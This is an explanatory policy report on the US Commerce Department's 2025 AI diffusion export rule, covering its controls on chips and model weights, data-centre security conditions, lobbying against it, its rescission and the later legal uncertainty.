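| Germany | Germany | AIA, with secure storage |
| Germany | India | AIA, with secure storage |
| India | Germany | Licence, presumption of denial |
| India | India | Licence, presumption of denial |
| Germany | China | Licence, and no exception available |

A German company could therefore hold controlled weights in India, although it could not use AIA to send H100s there. BIS was more flexible about where weights were stored because American developers might need to keep models near their foreign customers. For example, a developer could provide faster service to users in Mumbai by storing a copy of its model in a secure data centre nearby, without giving an Indian company possession of it.

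Gibson Dunn wrote that first-tier countries would generally face no restrictions on access to weights. This fairly describes who could receive them, but AIA's wording appears to require secure storage even in first-tier countries such as Germany and Japan.

#### Employees from other countries

Under US export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export", even if both people are in the United States. Applying this principle strictly to model weights would have required AI developers to get licences for many of their own engineers.

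BIS removed this requirement for "permanent regular employees" of companies headquartered in the first tier or owned by a first-tier parent. An Indian engineer on the permanent staff of a US developer could have worked with controlled weights without a licence, but the same engineer at an Indian company's California subsidiary would not have had this exemption. Developers would also have had to check whether their contractors counted as permanent regular employees.

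### Models trained outside the United States

BIS wrote a foreign direct product rule for weights because a control on weights exported from the United States would have missed models trained elsewhere. The rule covered any closed model above the threshold that a company trained abroad on advanced chips subject to the EAR. Since most advanced chips were subject to the EAR, Gibson Dunn concluded that few closed models above the threshold would fall outside the controls.

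If a company in Brazil trained such a model on controlled chips from Taiwan, the weights also came under the EAR. They stayed under the EAR even if the company fine-tuned the model on other hardware or stored the weights at lower precision.

Some transfers of model weights covered by the EAR did not need a licence. A French company that trained a model in France could have used AIA to copy the weights to its own secure data centre in Brazil. But a Brazilian company that trained a similar model in Brazil would have needed a US licence to give a copy to another Brazilian company, and BIS would have presumed denial. The licence requirement could apply even if the developer, recipient and model were all non-American, which illustrates why Gibson Dunn called the rule's scope "breathtaking".

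Export controls already covered files. BIS's legal innovation was to apply the foreign direct product rule to weights. Earlier rules of this kind covered goods from factories that used US equipment. For weights, BIS treated the chips and servers in a data centre as major parts of a "plant" and the trained model as its product. It also defined controlled weights by the amount of computation used to train them, whereas it had defined controlled chips by what they could do.

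The control applied to exports, reexports and transfers of model weights, but not to possession alone. A Brazilian company that trained a model above the threshold on its own chips and never gave anyone else a copy might not have needed a licence for the weights. To prevent such training, BIS had to rely on the conditions it attached to chips.

### Training for outsiders

Those conditions were stricter for approved data centre companies than for buyers that signed the AIA certificate. Unless BIS gave permission, approved companies could not train a controlled model outside the first tier, even for themselves, or rent out computing power for an outsider to train one. An approved Malaysian company could own 320,000 H100s by 2027, far more than it needed to reach 10^26, but its approval did not allow it to train a controlled model with them.

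Approved companies could fine-tune a controlled model outside the first tier, as long as this took no more than 25% of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit was 5 × 10^25, more than Meta had used to train Llama 3.1 405B from scratch. A US cloud company could therefore have done a lot of specialised training in Malaysia.

BIS took a softer approach to cloud companies in the United States. Suppose an Indian company's US subsidiary rented a cluster in Ohio and trained a model above the threshold. Giving the subsidiary the weights there would not be an export, but it could then send them to its parent in India. To address this risk, BIS added "red flag 28" to its list of warning signs for exporters.

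Under red flag 28, a cloud company that helped such a customer train a controlled model should ask whether the customer intended to export it. If so, the cloud company should apply for a licence or tell the customer that the customer had to apply. BIS warned that a company that ignored the risk might be aiding and abetting an illegal export. The guidance did not ban the training itself, and the Indian subsidiary could still keep and use its model in Ohio.

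The largest US cloud companies might have had less freedom than this suggests, because the ban on training for outsiders applied to an approved company together with all its parents and subsidiaries. Read literally, it covered their data centres in the US as well as those abroad. On that reading, a company that sought universal approval to expand abroad would have had to turn away some foreign-owned customers at home.

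### Using a model without holding it

The rule placed no new restrictions on application programming interfaces (APIs). An API lets a customer's software send a request to a model and receive the answer, while the weights stay on the provider's computers. A bank in Lisbon or a start-up in Mumbai could still build products on the most advanced US models, and people could keep using chatbots. BIS promised not to restrict APIs or the renting of chips for inference (running finished models) unless it placed equivalent restrictions on computing power in the United States.

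Another condition required approved companies to keep any controlled weights in first-tier countries, or in secure facilities elsewhere that a first-tier company owned or operated. A company from Malaysia, a second-tier country, could therefore run open models and smaller closed ones in its own data centre with national approval, but not a model covered by ECCN 4E091 unless a first-tier company operated the site. Otherwise, it could offer customers such a model only by sending their requests to someone else's data centre.

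API access gives a customer most of a model's practical value, but the provider can still refuse dangerous requests, keep records of use and close the account. A customer who has the weights can keep running the model even after a dispute with its developer. BIS wanted to keep malicious users from having that control. But limiting customers to API access would also have made a Portuguese hospital or an Indian ministry dependent on a foreign company, though BIS did not base its case for the restriction on any suspicion of them.

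Customers could also partly get around the control by collecting a model's answers through an API and training their own model on them. If those answers accounted for more than 10% of the new training, the rule for generated data would have added the original model's training operations to the new model's total. That total could then have exceeded 10^26 operations, bringing the new model under the control. But BIS would have had to know where the training data came from, which is much harder to check than the number of chips in a building.

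### Was training compute a good measure of danger?

BIS called the amount of computation used in training a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends largely on the number of weights, the amount of data and the computation used. Developers also set a computing budget before training, so they can tell in advance whether a model will be controlled, whereas they learn its abilities only by testing it.

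BIS cited a consensus that more computation improves performance "given a fixed model architecture", but the control needed a broader claim. Developers keep changing their architectures and training methods, so two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in ability. The rule also counted only training computation, although a model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computation on each answer.

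Specialised models could have fallen outside the control no matter how dangerous they were. The model in BIS's example, trained on chemical or biological data, could be far smaller than a general-purpose chatbot. If its developer had trained it with 10^24 operations, ECCN 4E091 would not have covered it.

BIS reasoned that controlling models below the threshold would achieve little, because their weights were already in many countries and similar models were available from foreign sources. That is a good reason not to control general-purpose models behind the frontier, but a weaker one for a specialised biological model that only one laboratory has. A government can use a computation threshold to choose which few models to examine closely, but BIS also used it to decide which ones needed a licence. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear and said it would consider them.

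### How open models would have affected the control

The moving threshold made the control on any given model temporary. BIS noted that leading developers were scaling up their models several-fold each year. Suppose the largest closed models used four times as much computation each year, and matching a closed model took as many operations as its developer had used. The control would then have covered only closed models with more than a quarter of the largest one's computation if open models were always a year behind, or more than half if they were six months behind.

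With the largest closed model at 8 × 10^26, a one-year gap would have put the threshold at 2 × 10^26, and a six-month gap at 4 × 10^26. If open models had caught up completely, the control would have covered almost nothing. BIS presented delay as one of the rule's benefits because it would give developers and governments time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the weights spread. By that standard, a control that delayed access to each model by a year could succeed even if it never stopped anyone permanently, but a delay of a few months would have been much less useful.

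Open models could also catch up without raising the threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published the weights of DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024, a few weeks before BIS issued the rule. The model uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By BIS's formula, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the threshold. DeepSeek reported that the model outperformed Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had trained with more than eleven times as much computation, on most of the benchmarks it tested.

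The control did not cover DeepSeek-V3, because its weights were public. An efficient open model like it would have done little to exempt closed competitors from the control, because BIS measured the operations needed to match the best open model using the most efficient published methods. If a future Chinese open model equalled the best closed ones and took only 10^25 operations to reproduce, the threshold would have stayed at 10^26. A US developer whose closed model had taken 3 × 10^26 operations would still have needed a licence to send it to a Portuguese bank, even though the bank could download the equally good Chinese model for free.

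The moving threshold would have accounted well for open models' improvements from more computing power but poorly for improvements from better methods, even though BIS's argument about incentives applied equally to both. BIS could have corrected this by comparing the models' benchmark results directly, but exporters would then have been less certain in advance about which models they could send abroad, and the agency would have had to decide which benchmarks to trust.

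## What security did data centres have to provide, and could it have stopped theft?

The diffusion rule required the companies with the most generous access to chips and weights to protect them. BIS listed the conditions in the 19 numbered paragraphs of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR. The conditions applied in full to approved data centre companies, whether their approval was universal (UVEU) or national (NVEU). Companies that received controlled weights under License Exception AIA had to follow only paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which deal with the security of buildings and networks, AI systems and staff.

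The Bureau of Industry and Security's preamble referred to "validated entities operating under secure conditions". To be validated, a company had to show that it was independent of China and the other countries in Group D:5. The remaining conditions covered the chips and weights it held.

### Foreign influence over the company

BIS would not approve a company if it, its parents or its subsidiaries had ties to military or intelligence bodies covered by BIS's end-user rules. In AGORA's copy of the text, these ties include research agreements and joint activities, and the test also applies to what employees do in their professional roles.

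BIS also planned to examine applicants' ownership, using the "foreign ownership, control or influence" test that the US government applies to contractors who handle classified information. It added other factors, including the company's finances, counterintelligence concerns about its leaders and any record of unauthorised technology transfers. Of an applicant's foreign links, only those to Macau and D:5 countries counted against it, so a Saudi fund's stake in a data centre company was not a problem in itself.

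Approved companies had to report shareholdings and loans from investors in those countries. BIS exempted stakes below 1% or $1 million, whichever was lower, but only if the company's shares traded mainly in a first-tier country. A company that traded mainly in Mumbai, for example, had no exemption. Even with the exemption, a company worth $100 billion could have to report a tiny Chinese stake, because $1 million is 0.001% of its shares.

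An applicant also had to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from companies headquartered in D:5 countries, or on equipment the US Federal Communications Commission had listed as a security risk, such as Huawei's. A company with Chinese switches throughout its data centres might have had to replace them before it knew whether BIS would approve it. Every applicant, American or not, had to follow the US Treasury's restrictions on investing in Chinese technology companies.

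### Loss of chips

BIS relied largely on counts to track chips. Twice a year, approved companies had to send it two reports. The first listed the chips the company held, when they had arrived and, for NVEUs, the company's customers. The second gave the number and types of chips at each site, the total computing power of the company with its parents and subsidiaries, and any chips lost, damaged or sold. The wording appears to leave second-tier sites out of the site-by-site count, probably by mistake, since those sites worried BIS most. BIS could also inspect companies' records and data centres.

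A chip can be missing for up to six months before a six-monthly count reveals it. For chips in transit, BIS required the company to agree a security plan with the chip supplier, check each shipment on arrival and report any theft or tampering within 30 days.

A UVEU had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries. NVEU applicants had to explain how they would verify that their chips stayed in the approved country. BIS suggested timing a message from a nearby secure server to the chips and back. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 2 milliseconds cannot have come from more than 200 kilometres away. If the server were in Kuala Lumpur, a 2-millisecond reply would rule out Singapore, which is about 300 kilometres away, but a 5-millisecond reply would not. BIS set no standard of accuracy and required only an overview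 of the applicant's ability to make such checks.

Approved companies also needed procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips". BIS did not explain what these should contain, and a private company can do little if its host government sends in the police. BIS had a stronger political safeguard. If either the US or the host government ended the arrangement between them, BIS could revoke NVEU status in that country and might also stop UVEUs from operating there. That would have cut off future shipments without recovering the chips already in the country.

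### Loss of weights

Copying model weights leaves the original in place, so an inventory count would not reveal the theft. BIS therefore concentrated on prevention, and took most of its standards from those the US government uses for its own computer systems.

In paragraph 14, BIS required data centres to provide security at the High level of FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies. This level is meant for data whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. It includes about 400 controls from NIST 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology that covers matters such as who can log in, how staff investigate incidents and who can enter the building. BIS also named nine individual controls, including continuous guards and tests of whether an intruder could get past the building's physical defences.

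Companies had to rate controlled weights and unpublished training techniques "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability under another federal standard, FIPS 199. They therefore had to assume that a leak, tampering or a loss of access would each cause severe harm.

An outside assessor had to confirm every year that the data centre met these standards. The assessor had to be accredited by FedRAMP and to have previously certified a cloud provider at the High level. A data centre company in Poland would probably have had to hire one from the United States.

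The building had to meet parts of the US Defense Department's design standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence. The server areas could not have windows. The company also needed either guards on patrol around the clock or an alarm system with a 15-minute response time.

Paragraph 15 added protections specific to AI. Companies had to follow the US National Security Agency's guidance sheet *Deploying AI Systems Securely* and related recommendations from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. They also had to log how people used their models and store controlled weights on devices that no other organisation used.

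The most unusual requirement limited how fast data could leave the system. The weights of large models are large files, so such a limit can make copying them take months rather than hours. For every interface that gave access to the weights, the company had to determine how much output its legitimate work required, cap output at that rate and monitor it. If the weights could still leave within six months at that rate, the company could offer access only through a narrow API, such as one for running or fine-tuning the model, and had to secure that API against extraction of the weights.

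A closed model with 405 billion weights, the same number as Llama 3.1 405B, would take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sending that much data over six months would require a rate of about 51 kilobytes a second. A service that answers thousands of customers at once would exceed this rate, so most commercial services would have needed the narrow API. For a model with a tenth as many weights, the limit would be about 5 kilobytes a second.

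Paragraph 18 required a company to plan how it would vet everyone with access to the data centre or its systems. The company could not give unescorted access to people on US sanctions lists, or to anyone who had worked for a government, military or intelligence service based in Macau or a D:5 country. Former employees of private companies headquartered there needed additional checks. BIS based the test on past employers rather than nationality, so a Chinese citizen who had worked only for German companies was not automatically excluded. Read literally, the rule did exclude a former state-school teacher from Lebanon, who would have worked for the government of a D:5 country.

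The company also had to run an insider threat programme, which looks for signs that people with legitimate access might misuse it.

### Who had to meet the conditions

BIS attached these conditions to particular kinds of permission, so many owners of chips and weights did not have to meet them.

| Company | Conditions from Supplement No. 10 |
|---|---|
| Approved data centre company (UVEU or NVEU) | All that applied to its type of approval |
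| First-tier company receiving exported weights under AIA | Paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, at the site that stored the weights |
| First-tier company buying chips under AIA | None |
| Second-tier company buying chips under the small-purchase exception (LPP) | None |
| Second-tier company buying chips under an ordinary licence | None automatically, though BIS could attach conditions to the licence |
| US developer keeping its own weights in the United States | None, unless it was also an approved data centre company |

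The last row mattered most for theft, because the leading US developers held some of the world's most valuable weights. The control did not apply to merely possessing weights, so a developer that trained and stored a model in Ohio had no duty under the rule to protect them. The same was true of a German developer that trained a model in Germany and never sent it to anyone.

US cloud companies may have been an exception. Paragraph 14 refers to "the VEU's datacenters" without limiting the phrase to those abroad, so a cloud company seeking universal approval for a site in Malaysia might have had to bring its American sites up to the same standard. Developers renting the American sites would then have benefited too.

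The storage conditions would also have had little immediate effect. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold of 10^26 operations was roughly double the computation used to train the most advanced models as of January 2025, and concluded that the control would not affect existing models.

### Why a licence does not stop a thief

An export licence governs a transfer that the holder of model weights chooses to make. A developer that wants to send weights to a bank in Lisbon can apply for a licence and accept a refusal, but a thief does not apply. Sending stolen weights abroad would still break US export law, though the penalty matters only if the authorities can identify and reach the thief.

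BIS tried to use licences to make companies that thieves might target improve their security. An approved company that neglected its security could lose its status and its access to more chips. This gave the company a reason to invest in guards, assessors and staff checks, but only as long as it wanted something from BIS. The rule gave no such reason to a US developer that kept its weights and bought its chips in the United States.

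The restrictions on recipients could still have prevented some thefts. Thieves cannot steal weights from a poorly guarded data centre that never receives them, and fewer copies are easier to defend. BIS argued that storing weights abroad raised the risk of theft, but that is true only if domestic storage is safer. The rule did nothing to make storage at home safer for developers without data centre approval.

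### How strong was the required security?

BIS did not define which attackers its conditions were meant to keep out. The policy research organisation RAND (2024) had proposed a scale for this purpose in *Securing AI Model Weights*, based partly on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It has five security levels (SLs), and each includes all the protections of the levels below it:

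- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop most professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort.
- SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, such as disgruntled employees.
- SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading state hacking organisations.
- SL5 should stop most of the operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

The table compares some of the protections in this scale with BIS's conditions.

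| Protection | RAND level that introduces it | Supplement No. 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded data centre with restricted entry | SL2 | Required |
| Dedicated devices for weights | SL3 | Required, in the sense that no other organisation could use them |
| Insider threat programme | SL3 | Required |
| FedRAMP High standards | SL4 | Required |
| Vetting of investors | SL4 | Required for approved companies, but not for other holders of exported weights |
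| Limits on output rate | SL4, enforced by hardware | Required, but hardware enforcement not specified |
| Confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is processing it | SL4 | Not specified |
| Independent layers of security | Two at SL3, four at SL4, eight at SL5 | Several layers, number not specified |
| Weight storage on a completely isolated network | SL5 | Not required |

BIS's conditions most closely match RAND's SL3, with some parts of SL4. A data centre that met them would probably have kept out most criminals and made theft by an employee much harder, but it could not have been relied on to stop a capable state that had made the weights a priority. BIS could not have closed that gap by adding a few more requirements. RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could not protect an internet-connected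 system from a determined and capable state.

RAND warned that companies have a much harder time securing weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power against targets on their own soil. The rule allowed a US company to store controlled weights in a second-tier country of this kind if the site met the requirements in the three security paragraphs, although the site's guards and locks would offer little protection against the local authorities.

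RAND's levels are rough estimates. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what it takes to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also argued over limits on output, which BIS made compulsory. Some considered these limits extremely useful and cheap to adopt, while others thought they would seriously disrupt legitimate work without stopping thieves.

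AI companies have said little in public about how well they could resist a state. Anthropic was unusually explicit in May 2025, when it said that its new security measures for Claude Opus 4 were not designed to stop state programmes that specifically targeted the company. In *Security*, an undated talk for the research group FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She had to guess because the companies had not published their levels. If she was right, BIS would have required stronger security for model weights stored in Germany than many developers provided for the same weights at home.

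Work on the highest security level was still at an early stage in 2026. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published that May, proposed requirements for data centres that could plausibly withstand top-priority state operations. The requirements were meant to avoid slowing AI development too much, which had also been a major concern for RAND's experts.

### What is publicly known about theft

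RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in March 2023, after the company began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that another model had leaked and blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

Both leaks apparently came from people who had received the weights legitimately, not from intruders. Stricter control over recipients might therefore have prevented them, which supports BIS's decision to restrict who could hold a copy. But the diffusion rule would not have covered LLaMA, because by BIS's formula the largest version took about 5.5 × 10^23 operations to train, roughly half a percent of the threshold.

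RAND reported no confirmed case, up to mid-2024, of a state breaking into a company and stealing the weights of a frontier model. This is weak evidence that none had happened, because many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state operations they knew of had never become public. RAND also pointed to serious breaches at Google, Microsoft and several US intelligence agencies, despite their heavy investment in security. A company may not know that someone has copied its weights, or may know and have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

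There is also no record of how BIS's own conditions would have worked in practice. As Morrison Foerster noted, BIS told its enforcement officials not to enforce the rule, and this happened before paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 became binding.

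## Why was the rule dropped before it took effect?

The companies that sell and rent out AI chips attacked the diffusion rule before BIS published it. BIS still published it in January 2025, but the new administration abandoned it in May. In the months between, foreign governments and Republican senators also objected, while a smaller group of supporters wanted the administration to keep the rule and close its gaps.

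### January to April 2025

Ken Glueck, an executive vice president of the cloud company Oracle, began campaigning against the rule in December. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) called the proposal a worse idea than the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip that the US government could have unlocked. He predicted that the United States would hand most of the world's advanced AI projects to China. On 5 January, apparently after reading a near-final draft, Glueck (2025) called the rule "highly complex and wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*.

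Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied unsuccessfully against the rule. When BIS released it on 13 January, Ned Finkle, Nvidia's head of government affairs, published a statement partly addressed to the next president. In it, Nvidia credited the first Trump administration with laying the foundation for American success in AI. John Neuffer, president of the Semiconductor Industry Association, said the rule would hurt American chipmakers by giving up markets.

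The European Commission objected the same day. The *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said that the European Union should be able to buy American AI chips without limits, and called this "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". Virkkunen and Šefčovič had already raised their concerns with Biden's officials, and said they looked forward to working with Trump's.

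Gina Raimondo, Biden's Commerce secretary, defended the rule, saying it would protect national security without stifling innovation and took account of allies' wish to share in the benefits of AI (Fox Business, *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order*).

The new administration took office on 20 January and left the rule in place while it decided what to do. Oracle and Microsoft adapted their arguments to the new president's priorities. On 4 February, Glueck (2025), in *America Last*, accepted that beating China in AI was the defining economic and security issue of the time, but argued that the rule would work against that goal. Later that month, Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep* (2025) linked the rule to Trump's trade policy. Brad Smith, the company's president, had just joined Prime Minister Donald Tusk in Warsaw to announce a $700 million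 expansion of Microsoft's Polish data centres. He pointed out that workers in Indiana made generators for these sites, so limits on chips could also reduce US exports of ordinary machinery.

In April, seven Republican senators asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to scrap the rule. They warned that it would drive customers to "unregulated cheap substitutes" from China.

BIS had also invited public comments, and the rule's Federal Register entry lists 67 on docket BIS-2025-0001 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supported the framework in its submission. It argued that America's dominance in AI depended on keeping its advantage in computing power, and that the rule could extend this advantage by denying China access to powerful AI infrastructure.

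Anthropic still wanted changes, most of which would have made the rule stricter. It asked for stronger action against smuggling, including a lower limit on the number of chips that second-tier buyers could get without a licence. It also wanted to let second-tier countries with good security obtain more chips through agreements between governments. Anthropic had a commercial interest too, since it competes with Chinese developers and, unlike Nvidia, does not depend on selling chips abroad.

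### The objections and the replies

#### Cost and complexity

Glueck joked that a regulation does harm in proportion to the number of new acronyms it contains. The diffusion rule added AIA, LPP, ACM, UVEU and NVEU, each with its own conditions. Finkle called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" (Fortune, 2025), though the published version filled only 41 dense pages in the Federal Register.

The White House answered that the overwhelming majority of orders were small enough to need no licence. That addressed the concerns of small buyers, such as a university ordering 200 chips, but did little to address those of Oracle or Microsoft, which placed far larger orders and would have had to track their chips by country and by share of their worldwide total.

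#### Second-tier status

Some critics objected to the ranking of countries as well as the limits. Smith wrote that Polish leaders were asking why the United States had "relegated" them to the second tier. Glueck thought it made no sense to put Israel in the same group as Yemen. At a Senate hearing in May, Smith said that through the rule, the United States had told 120 nations that they "couldn't necessarily count on us" for AI, as ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* reported.

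The rule's designers could reply that the tiers reflected differences in chip controls and diversion risk, not a ranking of friends, and that governments could get a higher limit by aligning their policies with those of the United States. But Poland would still have had a limit after doing everything BIS asked, while Germany had none. The rule also grouped countries with very different records on export control, which made it hard for a government like Poland's to see its place as a technical judgment.

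#### The EU single market

The rule put ten EU member states in the first tier and 17 in the second. Members of the European Parliament complained that this division endangered the single market, where goods and companies are supposed to move freely. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), a briefing for a debate that February, lists the 17, including Poland, Austria and Malta.

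The rule would have treated EU countries differently. A German company could have bought any number of H100s for Munich, but would have needed a licence or another exception to move some of them to its office in Prague. Under the headquarters test, a Czech company could not have used the first-tier exception even for a data centre in Munich.

*European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (Science|Business, 2025) reported fears that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, warned that the rule could hinder Poland's digitalisation strategy and discourage first-tier companies from building data centres there. PISM also expected unequal access to cause tension within the EU.

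The best reply from the rule's defenders was that national authorities, not Brussels, decide on most export licences in the EU, so assessing each country separately was reasonable. Companies in Prague could also have rented chips in Munich for most purposes. Neither point addressed the Commission's main objection that a US regulation would have treated companies differently inside a market designed to treat them alike.

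#### Timing and consultation

BIS issued the rule a week before the change of president. Finkle complained that the outgoing administration had drafted it "in secret" and was undermining America's leadership. The White House had cited ten months of contacts with companies, Congress and allies, and several of the loudest critics had evidently known enough about the draft to lobby against it. But those contacts were private, and BIS did not publish a proposal for comment. It invited public comments only once the rule was in force.

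BIS gave companies four months before they had to comply, which partly addressed the complaint about timing because the new administration had a chance to review the rule. The delay also made the rule easy to drop, because by May no company had been required to obtain a licence under the new worldwide requirement and no country had used up its limit.

#### Lost sales

Nvidia earned more from sales abroad than in the United States, and 17% of its revenue came from China, according to Fortune. Earlier controls already covered China, so the rule newly threatened Nvidia's sales in other countries. Critics feared that Chinese suppliers would win those customers. Breaking Defense (2025) drew a comparison to the drone market, which Chinese companies came to dominate after the United States limited its own exports.

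The rule's defenders answered that first-tier sales would stay unlimited and that second-tier buyers could still get large quantities through approved companies. They also thought US and allied firms were far enough ahead that buyers would accept conditions. For the critics' political case, it was enough that buyers might start looking for alternatives, whether or not Chinese companies could really have replaced American chips.

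### What Commerce did in May 2025

Until early May, the administration seemed likely to rewrite the rule. According to Finance News Network's *Trump to scrap Biden-era AI chip export curbs*, officials considered replacing the tiers with country-by-country agreements, which would have let Trump use chips as leverage in trade talks. They also considered cutting the amount a buyer could receive without a licence from about 1,700 H100s to 500, a change in the direction Anthropic wanted. Wilbur Ross, Commerce secretary in Trump's first term, called the plan "still a work in progress". Glueck expected significant changes to the rule.

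On 7 May, Commerce called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and confirmed that a much simpler one would replace it. It formally announced the rescission on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply and while the comment period was still open. The department's main reasons, given in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), were that the rule would have stifled innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

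Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. BIS promised to publish a regulation formalising the rescission and to issue a replacement later, but set no date for either. It issued guidance on Chinese chips, AI training and smuggling the same day. The rule's text stayed in the EAR.

Commerce reworded its release within days. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a law firm's summary, noted an updated version on 16 May. Commerce had first claimed that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, but in the new version it only alerted companies to the risks of using them. It also wrote in one version that it had "initiated" a rescission of the diffusion rule and in another that it had "announced" one. Neither word meant that Commerce had completed the rescission,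 which became important a year later.

### Was it foreign pressure, industry pressure or the new president?

The rule was probably dropped mainly because the administration changed. Nvidia, Oracle and the European Commission had all raised their main objections with Biden's officials, who issued the rule anyway. Those objections changed little between January and May, when Trump's officials dropped the rule.

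The change of president only partly explains why the rule was dropped. At almost the same time as the diffusion rule, the Biden administration published another rule that tightened the checks chip factories had to make on their customers. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the two as working together to close off China's access to advanced computing. The Trump administration kept the factory rule, made parts of it stricter in November 2026, and also kept the 2022 and 2023 controls on China. It therefore did not reject chip controls in general, or everything the Biden administration had done in its last week. The rule it dropped was the one that limited sales to friendly countries and that the largest American chip and cloud companies had united against.

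Industry pressure probably explains why the administration dropped the rule instead of keeping a version with fewer tiers or a lower licence-free limit. Commerce gave the companies' complaints about innovation and bureaucracy as its first reason. This suggests that the industry influenced the decision but doesn't prove it, because officials could have already decided to drop the rule and then used the industry's arguments to justify it.

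Foreign pressure is harder to separate from the other two. Commerce's second reason was the one that Poland and the European Commission had given, and the Commission welcomed the decision. Trump was visiting the Gulf that week, where several governments wanted more chips. But Microsoft, which had its own reasons to want unrestricted data centres in Poland, helped bring the complaint about Poland to Washington. Foreign governments' objections seem to have counted most when they matched the interests of an American company or the president's own plans.

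### The rule's legal status until November 2026

For exporters, the immediate effect was close to a repeal. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, advised clients in May 2025 that the announcement appeared to restore the earlier rules, even though the rule's text had not changed. A seller could again ship H100s to Poland without a licence, but still needed one for countries on BIS's earlier lists of concern and for any company with a parent in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country such as China. The firm considered the control on model weights "effectively" gone.

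BIS took much longer to change the text. It titled the rulemaking "Rescinding: Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", but wrote in the government's regulatory agenda that it planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule. In February 2026 it sent a rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House office that reviews regulations, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026). The diffusion rule was still in the regulations that spring.

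#### The GAO decision

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to examine the announcement. She relied on the Congressional Review Act, which requires an agency to send each new rule to Congress before it can take effect and gives Congress a fast procedure to overturn it. Commerce had not sent the announcement to Congress.

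In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of 12 May, GAO agreed with Commerce that the announced rescission was only a plan, so there was nothing yet for Congress to review. But GAO found that the announcement's order not to enforce the diffusion rule was itself a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

Commerce had argued that the order was not a final action and merely told the public how the department would use its discretion. GAO replied that the order was not preliminary, because Commerce had issued no draft and had not asked for comments. On discretion, GAO contrasted the order with a student loan policy that for a year did not penalize borrowers for missed payments. Those borrowers still owed the money and interest kept growing, whereas Commerce was acting as though exporters' obligations no longer existed. Commerce had also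 weakened its case by telling GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace and third parties".

The decision did not force Commerce to enforce the rule, because GAO cannot compel an agency to follow its reading of the Act, but it did make exporters' legal position less secure. Pillsbury, another law firm, warned that the diffusion rule remained legally in effect and that the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law. If a company had shipped 5,000 H100s to Warsaw without a licence in June 2025, a future administration might in theory have pursued it until June 2030. Pillsbury thought it at least arguable that the company could defend itself by showing it had relied on BIS's announcement. Later owners of the chips were also at risk, because the EAR's General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone who knows an item was exported illegally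 from buying, selling or servicing it.

#### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

Leaving the text in place also created confusion about the older controls on China. For the most powerful chips, the diffusion rule had moved the 2023 licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries from section 744.23 of the EAR into section 742.6, where it became part of the new worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, some exporters asked whether the older one had lapsed too. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) traces the uncertainty to the requirement's move between sections.

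At the end of May 2026, an anonymous memo titled "The floodgates have quietly opened" circulated in Washington. The memo claimed that the administration had in effect left Chinese companies free to obtain the most advanced chips. Two days later, on a Sunday, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), which stated that exporters still needed licences for companies with a parent in China, because that requirement was older than the diffusion rule. Data centres did not have to stop using chips they already had.

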